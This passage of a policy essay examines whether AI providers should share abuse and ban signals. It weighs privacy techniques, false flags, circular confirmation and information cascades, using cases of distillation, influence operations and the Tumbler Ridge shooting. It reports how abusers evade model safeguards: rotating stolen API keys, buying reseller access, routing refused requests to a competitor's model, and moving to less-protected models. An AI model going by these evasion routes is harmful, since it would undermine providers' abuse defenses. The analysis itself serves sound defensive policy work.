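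This protects Dana far better than a plain hash, but a recipient can still guess by adding Dana's phone number to its list of supposed applicants and seeing whether it matches. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) and Hagen and colleagues both warn that private set intersection does not stop such attacks. However, each guess now needs a reply from the originator, which can limit how many it answers. These limits have to be strict to work. Hagen and colleagues checked every US mobile number against the messaging app Signal in a few weeks, using a single laptop and very few other resources.

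*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a version for larger groups, which reveals an entry only if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists. Each institution turns each of its entries into a mathematical fragment. Enough fragments of the same entry combine into a recognisable value, while fewer reveal nothing. In a test with the network logs of 33 institutions, each with up to 144,045 addresses, the system found the shared addresses in 170 seconds. AI providers could use this method to reveal only users whom, say, three of them had flagged independently.

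None of this corrects a wrong flag. If Ben is the security researcher and the originator misread his conversation, the calculation matches him as reliably as it would match a criminal. The secrecy also makes a mistake harder to undo. The originator never learns that the recipient found Ben on the list, so it doesn't know whom to tell when it reverses the flag, and the recipient has to run the comparison again to find out.

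### Correct flags that reach the wrong person

Even if a flag correctly describes what happened on an account, the recipient can match it to the wrong person.

Network addresses cause this most often, or at least most visibly. Internet providers ran short of addresses under IPv4, the older standard still in wide use, so many now put large numbers of subscribers behind one public address. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, a study by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found that a single address can stand for hundreds or even thousands of people, who usually don't know they share it. On average, automated programs sent 7% of the traffic from these shared addresses and 13.1% of the traffic from other addresses, yet Cloudflare's customers throttled the shared addresses three times as often.

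Regions that came online later received fewer IP addresses, so people there tend to share them more. Giotsas and Fayed found the heaviest sharing in Africa and parts of Asia, so an exchange that matched on addresses would tend to refuse innocent people there more often. Their classifier distinguished shared addresses from other kinds with 98% accuracy, which suggests that an originator could label an address as shared, or leave it out, before sending a signal.

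Phone numbers pass from one person to another. About 35 million US numbers go back into circulation each year, according to the Federal Communications Commission's notice *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2018). Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, sampled 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new subscribers and found 171 still tied to existing accounts at popular websites. If providers shared bans by phone number, someone who took one of those numbers could inherit a stranger's ban. A date on the signal would let the receiving provider ask whether the customer had the number at the time.

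One payment card often pays for several people's accounts. If a company pays for 40 employees' accounts with one card and a provider bans one employee for fraud, the card also matches the other 39. Families that share a card have the same problem. Anthropic treated shared payment methods as evidence that the DeepSeek accounts were working together, which was reasonable given that the accounts also had synchronised traffic and identical patterns. A provider that receives only the card number doesn't have that other evidence.

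Theft is the hardest case, because every identifier belongs to the customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes criminals who the company suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole API keys from victims they had broken into and used one for roughly three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an online identity service and continue an attack on a nonprofit. Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits of a stolen key, because the activity appears to be the owner's.

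Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the attackers and worked with victims. It does not report flagging the owner of the key. But if an automated system had flagged the traffic and shared the owner's details before anyone recognised the theft, other providers might have cut off a victim in the middle of an emergency. The flag would still have been accurate in a narrow sense, since somebody was using that key to break into companies.

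Even a careful investigator can struggle to separate a thief's traffic from the key owner's. In another campaign in the same report, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. A signal with a time range and a description of the traffic would at least help the victim show which requests were not theirs.

Credential theft also weakens the safeguard of waiting until several providers agree. A Russian-speaking group tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys, including those for several AI providers. If the group had used them all, each provider could have flagged the vendor independently, and the vendor would have looked like a repeat offender. Checking official identity documents may not solve this either, because the same group set up fake verification sites that passed victims through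 a real identity check while capturing their documents and the verified session.

### How much of the reason to send

An originator can send anything from a single word to the whole conversation. In the researcher's case, the second provider would learn very different things from each of three formats.

| Format | What the second provider learns | What it still can't tell | What the researcher loses in privacy |
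|---|---|---|---|
| "Banned" | Another provider closed the account | Why, or how serious it was | The fact of using that service and losing access |
| "Banned: malware development" | The alleged violation | Whether the accusation is sound | A damaging accusation reaches another company |
| The reason and the conversation | What the researcher asked and how | Whether an employer had approved the work | The researcher's own words, perhaps with an employer's code |

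The bare mark is the most dangerous because it can seem very reliable. Suppose an originator bans 990,000 accounts as suspected bulk fakes and 10,000 as suspected malware developers. Of the bulk-fake bans, 99% are correct. Of the malware bans, only 8% are correct, the precision in the earlier example of a rare violation. Overall, 98% of the bans are correct, so a recipient that sees only "banned" could sensibly trust the mark. It would then refuse 9,200 people wrongly accused of writing malware if they all applied.

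A reason code separates the two groups, but the recipient also needs the originator's precision for each. Companies can also use the same code differently. One provider might apply "malware development" to a question about a virus, while another might reserve it for people who deploy one.

A reviewer needs evidence to spot an error. If the reviewer can read the researcher's conversation, they might notice that the questions concern detection, or that the code comes from a published sample. They might still need to ask for proof of employment, but would at least know what to ask. However, the details that clear an innocent person are often the ones that person least wants to share. The conversation could reveal the researcher's clients, unpublished work or health to a competitor's staff, and hackers could steal it from any company that stores a copy.

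The CNAS proposal firmly favors privacy, partly because US law restricts providers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. As a result, the recipient never receives the material most likely to show that a flag was wrong. A hashed prompt doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that two providers received the same text but not why the user wrote it.

An originator could keep the evidence and release it only when a recipient reports a match. Most flagged users' conversations would then never leave the company that flagged them, and someone could still check the evidence when a second company was about to act. But the recipient would have to name the person to request the evidence. The originator would then learn that a former customer was trying a competitor, which private set intersection had kept hidden from it.

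## What pooled signals could catch, and how banned users get around them

When a provider sends a flag or a conversation to a competitor, the flagged user loses some privacy. The argument for sharing anyway is that some abuse can't be detected from one provider's data alone, and that a ban has little effect on someone who can sign up elsewhere.

### What one provider cannot see

Suppose each provider reviews an account once it has made 100 suspicious requests in a month. An operator who sends 80 to each of five providers never triggers a review. If the providers added up their counts for that operator, the total would be 400, four times the threshold.

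Adding up counts also helps to tell abuse from chance. Suppose ordinary customers make an average of 20 suspicious-looking requests a month at each provider, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20. The operator's 80 requests at one provider are three standard deviations above the average, and a provider with millions of customers will have many innocent ones that far above it. Across all five providers, the average total is 100. If a customer's counts at different providers are unrelated, high and low counts partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only about 45 (20 × √5). The operator's total of 400 is almost seven standard deviations above the average, which very few innocent customers would reach by chance.

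Much of the variation comes from lasting differences between customers, since security researchers ask about malware at every provider they use. If the customers who are far above average at one provider are just as far above it at the others, the variation doesn't cancel out in the total. The standard deviation of the total is then 100, and the operator is still only three standard deviations above the average. Pooling clears people who had one odd month at one provider, but it doesn't help people whose work resembles abuse.

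Catching the operator who stops at 80 requests would also require much more sharing than an exchange of bans. No provider has flagged them, so a pool of flags would contain nothing about them. Providers would have to compare request counts for customers who haven't crossed any limit, almost all of whom are innocent. If each provider listed everyone above, say, 50 requests, they could reduce the exposure by using the version of private set intersection that reveals only people on several lists.

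Even a pooled count of suspicious requests would miss some operations, because each provider handles a different part of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that an app studio in China was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 fake personas chatted with at least 25,000 real people on a service that the studio advertised as fully human. Another company's model suggested replies for the studio's paid workers, and an image-editing model made profile pictures. Anthropic noted that no single conversation exposed the deception, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. It passed its findings to the other AI companies whose models the studio was using, and its account of the whole operation gave them more to look for than a count of suspicious requests would have.

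### Misuse at more than one provider

The clearest public example of one provider's warning leading another to an abuser comes from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offending on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. It removed the account and the organisation behind it.

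Anthropic used the tip as a lead and reached its own finding before acting. It did not publish the contents of the tip, so it is unclear whether OpenAI sent an identifier or only a description of the behaviour. The benefit was also modest. The posts had reached no real audience, so Anthropic placed the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence campaign spreads.

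Other cases show abusers using several models without any provider having warned another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described teams working with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm that claim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly reports that a China-based hacking group called Temp.HEX used Gemini and other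 AI tools to compile information on particular people, including targets in Pakistan.

Two of Anthropic's cases show abuse moving towards the provider with the weakest safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because they judged those less protected.

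In the other case, Anthropic blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The developer had built the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

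The virology case suggests that sharing signals can help but may not keep an operator out. Without a warning, the competitor might never have learned that it was receiving the requests Claude had turned down. But Anthropic could not keep the same operator off its own service, even with full knowledge of the operation.

These cases show that abusers move between providers, but not how often. Anthropic describes its published cases as notable rather than typical, and neither company has published the share of banned users who turn up at a competitor. That number largely determines how much a shared list could achieve. Two providers could estimate it before building such a list by using a version of private set intersection that reveals only how many entries their ban lists have in common.

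### Fraudulent accounts used for distillation

The largest numbers come from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, it reported further campaigns by seven companies. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, about nine times the total it had reported in February.

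Anthropic's September figures also show how few requests a campaign can send from each account. The averages below are based on Anthropic's totals and assume that each company used all of the reported accounts evenly.

| Company | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
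| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

Many paying customers send more than 13 requests a day, so volume alone would not have revealed a typical Xiaomi or Moonshot account. The evidence was the coordination between accounts. Similarly, a campaign that is hard for any one provider to detect may be obvious when several providers pool their signals.

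US companies appear to face the same opponents. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had not stopped it, according to the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, The News reported. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Google disclosed one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but did not give the number of accounts behind it.

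In February, Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, and that in some cases this helped it establish which company was responsible. It did not say that partners had helped it find accounts it would otherwise have missed.

When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some of the replacement accounts also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers serve several customers. Another provider could have used a description of that reseller network to find all three companies' campaigns. A list of the banned accounts would probably have helped much less, because it would have been out of date almost at once.

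This traffic also includes text from innocent people. The Moonshot requests in the table came from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model while the company secretly forwarded their questions to Claude. A provider that matched the text of those requests could suspect someone who had never opened a Claude account.

Sharing signals about distillation protects AI companies, but customers would be harmed by false positives. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that distillation does not typically endanger average users and that the risk falls on model developers and AI service providers. Distillation is therefore a good reason to share information about networks and query patterns, but a weak reason to refuse an individual customer just because a competitor flagged them.

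### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The argument for sharing is most emotive when lives are at stake. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

The most detailed first-hand account is a letter of 26 February from Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account, and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police. In an earlier statement, reproduced in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating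 policy* (2026), OpenAI said the tools and investigators that identified the account look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

Whether OpenAI's reviewers agreed with one another is disputed. McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. In November, OpenAI asked a US federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police. It also wants to keep the shooter's messages sealed, so the public can't judge how clear the warning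 was.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found the shooter's second ChatGPT account only after the shooter's name became public, although the company already had a system for spotting people who return after a ban for violence. OpenAI then gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when the shooter had opened it or what it contained.

Nothing in these statements suggests that the shooter used another company's chatbot. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, found traces of her on YouTube and Reddit, which are not AI providers. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) that other urgent cases had involved models besides ChatGPT, but they declined to name the models and were not speaking about Tumbler Ridge.

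On the known facts, sharing signals between providers would probably have changed nothing. The shooter is not known to have had an account with any other provider, and refusing to open one would not have alerted anyone who could intervene. OpenAI knew far more about the shooter than it could have shared with a competitor, and it still missed the second account on its own service.

Telling the police could have made a difference, although nobody can know what they would have done with the warning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The Canadian government also focused on referrals. Solomon asked the company to reconsider whether to send the RCMP each message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for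 safety reasons*).

In other cases, sharing might help because each provider holds only part of the evidence. One might have angry messages that name no target, while another has the same person's questions about a particular building. Neither would have enough to call the police alone, but together they might. An exchange could let one safety team send the other an urgent message about that person, with the conversations attached. A list of banned customers would not include those conversations.

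### How banned users get around a list

A shared list catches a banned person only if they use a service that checks the list and can recognise them. Abusers can avoid detection in several ways.

The simplest way around a ban is to use a new identity, which even an individual can do. One person in rural Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and said it expected the operator to try again, so it built detection based on how the operation behaved.

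Others buy access from resellers. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account's email address was randomly generated, so other providers would have learned nothing about the customers if Anthropic had shared it. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a professional trade in anonymous access, with automated sign-ups and a steady turnover of accounts. Some abusers use stolen accounts instead, which puts the victims' details on the shared list.

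An abuser can also go to a provider outside the exchange. A provider with few safeguards has little reason to join, and some companies benefit from the traffic. Anthropic found that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax, apparently to collect people's conversations with US models for training.

Providers can't use shared signals to stop someone from running an open-weight model privately, because that person doesn't need an account. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's part in the design work, but the finished system ran entirely on local models, so it kept running.

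Someone banned by mistake rarely does any of this, and usually signs up with the next provider under their own details. If they try a different email address, they look like someone evading a ban, which may convince the provider that the original flag was right.

A shared list is less accurate in use than when the original provider compiled it, because wrongly flagged people are more likely than real abusers to apply elsewhere with the same details. Suppose that 95% of wrongly flagged people do so, but only 20% of real abusers. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

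| Share of flags on the list that are correct | Share of matches at the next provider that are correct |
|---|---|
| 98% | 91% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 63% | 26% |
| 8% | 2% |

The 90% row works like this. Of 1,000 flagged people, 900 are abusers and 100 are innocent. The recipient recognises 180 of the abusers (20%) and 95 of the innocent (95%), so only 180 of its 275 matches are correct. In general, if *p* is the precision of the list, *a* the share of abusers who keep their details and *h* the share of innocent people who do, then

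precision of matches = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Matches are less reliable than the list itself whenever honest people keep their details more often than abusers do. The drop in reliability is small for a very accurate list but severe for a mediocre one. The 63% row uses the earlier estimate for malware flags that a human reviewer had confirmed. If a recipient refused everyone it matched from that list, about three in four of those refusals would be mistakes.

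People with one public identity are also easy to target deliberately. The Chinese law enforcement user in OpenAI's February report claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. If AI providers flagged users based on outside complaints and shared those flags, the same tactic could cut a dissident off from several services at once.

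Supporters of sharing can reply that many abusers are careless. OpenAI reports that some people running romance scams from Cambodia told ChatGPT they were scam workers, and that one gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Iranian propagandists hid their location to get access to Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions in conversation. Anthropic considers open malicious intent a sign that an abuser is not very sophisticated. People like this may well reuse an email address, and a shared list would stop some of them.

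Even people who evade a ban have to pay for new identities, lose time, and may end up with a weaker model. When a researcher was planning to engineer bird flu viruses, Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger models. The researcher relied instead on two of its weakest, which provided what Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical help. If several leading providers refused the same person, the effect could be similar. Losing access to stronger models matters most in fields such as biology and hacking, where a better model gives much more help, and less for scams, since a small model can write convincing romantic messages.

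A shared list may catch careless abusers, but they are also the easiest for the next provider to catch by itself. A person who tells one chatbot that they are a scammer will probably tell another. The benefit of sharing is preventing the harm they would do between opening the new account and getting caught. That harm could be a few days of scam messages, which the next provider can cut short by improving its own detection. It could also be one serious act that the provider would detect too late to prevent. An early warning is much more useful in that case, even if the provider has to investigate it first.

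## How one mistaken flag spreads to other providers

A provider that receives a warning about an applicant has to judge how likely the person is to be an abuser. If two other providers have flagged the person, the second flag may strengthen the case less than it appears to, depending on how the second provider made its decision.

### What a second flag adds

Bayes' rule gives the probability after new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, or 20%. For flags, the rule is

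odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of abusers flagged ÷ share of innocent users flagged)

The earlier detector catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On a service where 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 9,999 before any flag. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900, raising them to 900 to 9,999, a probability of about 8%.

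Suppose another provider flags the same person with an equally good detector whose mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. The odds go up by a factor of 900 again, to about 81 to 1, or a 99% probability that the flags are correct. Neither flag alone would justify a ban, but together they leave little doubt, which is a strong argument for pooling flags.

But if the other provider banned the person only because it had received the original signal, its ban adds no evidence. It would have banned an innocent person just as readily as an abuser, so the probability that the person is an abuser is still 8%. The person's file lists two bans either way, and a reader who assumes that the providers worked independently will put the probability at 99%.

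Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, because they find the same kinds of conversation suspicious. Suppose the other detector repeats 30% of the original one's false flags and 95% of its correct ones. Its flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3, and the probability rises from 8% to 22%. For a service with 10 million accounts, the three cases look like this:

| Where the other flag came from | Abusers with both flags | Innocent users with both flags | Share of double flags that are correct |
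|---|---|---|---|
| A detector with unrelated mistakes | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| A detector that repeats 30% of the false flags | 855 | 3,000 | 22% |
| A copy of the original flag | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

Even a small overlap between two detectors' false flags matters. For nine in ten users flagged by both to be flagged correctly, the second detector could repeat only about 1% of the first one's false flags.

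No AI provider appears to have published how much its false flags overlap with a competitor's. Research on language models offers indirect evidence, since at least one provider, Anthropic, uses them to build its classifiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% can't replace the 30% in the calculation, because it doesn't measure how often one model errs when the other does. But these results are a reason to doubt that detectors built on leading models make unrelated mistakes.

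A provider that has monitored someone and found nothing wrong also has evidence about them. If an independent detector of the same quality does not flag the person, the odds of abuse fall about tenfold, and the probability drops from 8% to about 1%. This assumes that an abuser would misbehave on both services, which may not be true. An exchange that shares only flags omits this evidence, so someone with one flag and four clean records looks the same as someone with one flag and no other accounts.

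### Circular confirmation

A copied flag can also return to the provider that issued it. Suppose provider A flags the security researcher from the earlier example and sends a signal to provider B, which closes the researcher's account in response. The researcher appeals to A. A's reviewer can't tell from the conversation whether the work was legitimate, so they check the exchange and find that B has banned the same person. Believing that B reached its own conclusion, the reviewer rejects the appeal.

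The researcher then appeals to B, whose reviewer sees that A upheld its ban on appeal. Both reviewers acted in good faith, and each relied on the other company. The second ban and the failed appeal now look like evidence for the original flag, although that mistaken flag caused both.

A's reviewer could avoid this by asking B why it banned the researcher. But B's record may contain only "malware development", the reason code that A sent. B's staff may not know that the ban was based on A's signal unless B recorded that too.

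False detections have also spread among antivirus companies, which share information about suspicious files. In 2010, the Russian company Kaspersky Lab uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs and shares the results. According to Softpedia, 14 other antivirus programs then used Kaspersky's findings without checking them. Krebs on Security (2015) gives a different account of the test, in which a German computer magazine created ten files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. In both accounts, the apparent consensus among many programs came from one false report.

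Researchers rely heavily on VirusTotal and combine the verdicts of many antivirus programs, which often disagree, according to *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* by Zhu, Shi and colleagues. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reports that their work also found widespread copying, in which programs change their verdicts to match those of other companies. A researcher who counts verdicts may therefore count one company's opinion several times.

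### Losing every account at once

Copying also increases how much an innocent person loses. Suppose each person uses five providers, and each provider wrongly bans 0.1% of its innocent users, independently of the others. An innocent person then has about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of at least one wrongful ban. Sharing doesn't change that chance, but if providers automatically block anyone another provider has banned, the person loses all five accounts after a single mistake.

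| Per million people with five accounts each | No sharing | Every ban copied automatically |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly banned at least once | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Accounts lost in total | 5,000 | 24,950 |
| People who lose all five accounts | Almost certainly none | 4,990 |

Expected losses rise about fivefold, and with ten providers they would rise about tenfold. The harm probably grows faster than that, because someone who loses all five accounts can't move their work to another service, as they could after losing only one.

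Fivefold is the upper limit because it assumes that every recipient recognises the person and refuses them without investigating. If recipients treated the signal as a lead and cleared 95% of the innocent people they investigated, total losses would rise from 5,000 accounts to about 6,000.

The increase is also smaller if the providers already make the same mistakes. If all five wrongly flagged the same people, those people would lose every account with or without an exchange. Security researchers may be closer to that situation than most users, so sharing could harm them less than the table suggests. Sharing would add the most harm for someone whose flag was a fluke, such as a novelist whose murder scene one classifier misclassified.

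### Information cascades

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1992, when Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, and separately Banerjee, showed how sensible people can reach a wrong decision by copying one another. In an *information cascade*, people find it best to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence shows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory and sets out a basic model, which can be restated with providers deciding whether to accept an applicant.

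Half of all applicants are abusers. Each provider has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. The providers decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. For an innocent applicant, the process runs as follows:

1. Ann's company follows its own evidence. It accepts the applicant with a probability of 70%.
2. Bob's company can infer Ann's evidence from her decision. If its own evidence agrees, it does the same. If not, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin.
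3. Carol's company sees two decisions. If both were refusals, they outweigh its own evidence, so it refuses the applicant even if that evidence is favourable. If both were acceptances, it accepts. If they differed, they cancel out and Carol's company starts afresh, as Ann's did.

Ann and Bob both accept the innocent applicant 59.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.85) and both refuse 19.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.65). In the other 21% of cases they disagree and the process restarts. About a quarter of the cascades that form, 19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), therefore lead to wrongly refusing the applicant. In those cascades, every later company also refuses, because it can't learn anything about Carol's evidence from her decision.

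A company deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others helps only a little. If the companies could see one another's evidence, the majority among five would be right 84% of the time, and the error rate would shrink towards zero as more joined.

A mistaken flag can spread more easily when the first company to judge a user has a slightly better reputation. If the others know that its evidence is a little more accurate than theirs, the second company follows it even when its own evidence disagrees, and so does every company after that. The whole group then relies on one company's evidence. A small AI provider that trusts a large one to have better detection could do the same.

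The model's figure of one in four is not a forecast for AI providers, because several of its assumptions do not hold for them. Abusers make up far less than half of all applicants. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, two refusals based on evidence that is only 70% accurate should not persuade anyone to refuse an applicant. Providers also act on much stronger evidence than in the model, which should make wrong cascades rarer.

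An exchange of flags also differs from the model in ways that make wrong cascades more likely. In the model, Bob can see that Ann accepted someone, and an acceptance can cancel out a refusal. An exchange would report only refusals, so it would push companies only toward refusing. The model also assumes that the companies' evidence is independent and that everyone knows when a decision was a copy. Those who decide after Carol know that she copied, so they give her decision no weight. A reviewer who doesn't know which bans are copies may treat five bans as five findings.

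Providers can also learn from what happens later, which the basic model leaves out. A provider that accepts an abuser may catch them and correct its mistake, but one that refuses an innocent person never sees how they would have behaved, so it can't discover its mistake.

Wrong cascades are easy to break in the model because they rest on little evidence. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) discusses laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt in which many participants ignored the crowd and followed their own information. Their decisions gave new evidence to whoever came next. In an exchange, a provider that always investigated for itself would also give the others new evidence, as long as they heard about the people it cleared.

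The option to check the facts also helps, but unevenly. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) models people who can sometimes prove one of two possible truths but never the other. The option lowers the average chance of a wrong final decision. It eliminates wrong conclusions in one direction but makes them more common in the other, because a failure to produce proof counts as evidence. Applied to accounts, the result favours innocent users if only abuse can be proved. If only innocence can be proved, for example with an employer's letter, an innocent person without one may be worse off than if nobody could ask for it.

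### When many companies rely on one system

Companies that use the same system can also make the same mistake without watching one another. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any one company's alternative. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), monoculture arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Small AI providers that license the same moderation tool may be in this position.

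Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that monoculture can shut the same person out everywhere, and that this is wrong even if the excluded people share no race, sex or other social category. That describes the hypothetical researcher's situation well.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute this for hiring. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Peng and Garg (2023) assume the same in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, which models a market with a fixed number of places. A shared algorithm may change who the ten are, but it can't increase their number. Someone rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because the next employer chooses from a smaller pool.

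Hedden and Raghavan concede that the exclusion argument works if each company accepts everyone above a fixed standard. They consider this unrealistic for hiring, since it would mean that using varied algorithms created more jobs. But AI providers work roughly this way. They don't have a set number of accounts, so refusing the researcher doesn't free one for anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan's best defence of shared hiring algorithms therefore doesn't extend to shared bans.

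They also point out that discrimination by a single system may be easier to find and correct than the combined effect of many. They argue that an algorithm that combines several others can do at least as well as using them separately, although it may be impractical. For AI providers, the equivalent would be to weigh several independent assessments of a person together rather than repeat one provider's verdict.

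In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example of the two detectors, each wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users, so chance alone would give both flags to one in a million. If one detector repeats 30% of the other's false flags, the actual share is 300 in a million, and the result is 300.

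Researchers used census and credit records to train models for related predictions, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so a provider that audited only its own accuracy would miss the increase in shared failures. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for racial bias could miss it.

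Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, so relying on the same supplier doesn't always lead to the same mistakes. In the image tests, models built on a shared one failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch on a small set of pictures, which surprised the researchers.

A newer test suggests that models from different companies also come to make similar decisions without sharing anything directly. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten providers choose between two job candidates in thousands of invented cases. The share of candidates rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% before *post-training*, the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to 17.3% after it. If each model had chosen at random, the share would have been about 0.1%.

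Much of this agreement probably reflects a shared view of who was better qualified, which employers would want. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. The share of candidates that all ten models rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on race, sex and age. An unfair preference can therefore spread through an industry along with better judgment, and the same could happen with abuse detectors as their makers improve them.

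### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

A well-documented case from US terrorist watchlists shows how linked lists can affect one person. In November 2004, an FBI agent filled in a form to nominate Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architecture scholar studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, for the government's central terrorist database. He ticked the boxes the opposite way from the instructions and put her on the no-fly list by mistake, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014). On 2 January 2005, police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport and held her for about two hours. The government conceded at trial that she posed no threat to national security.

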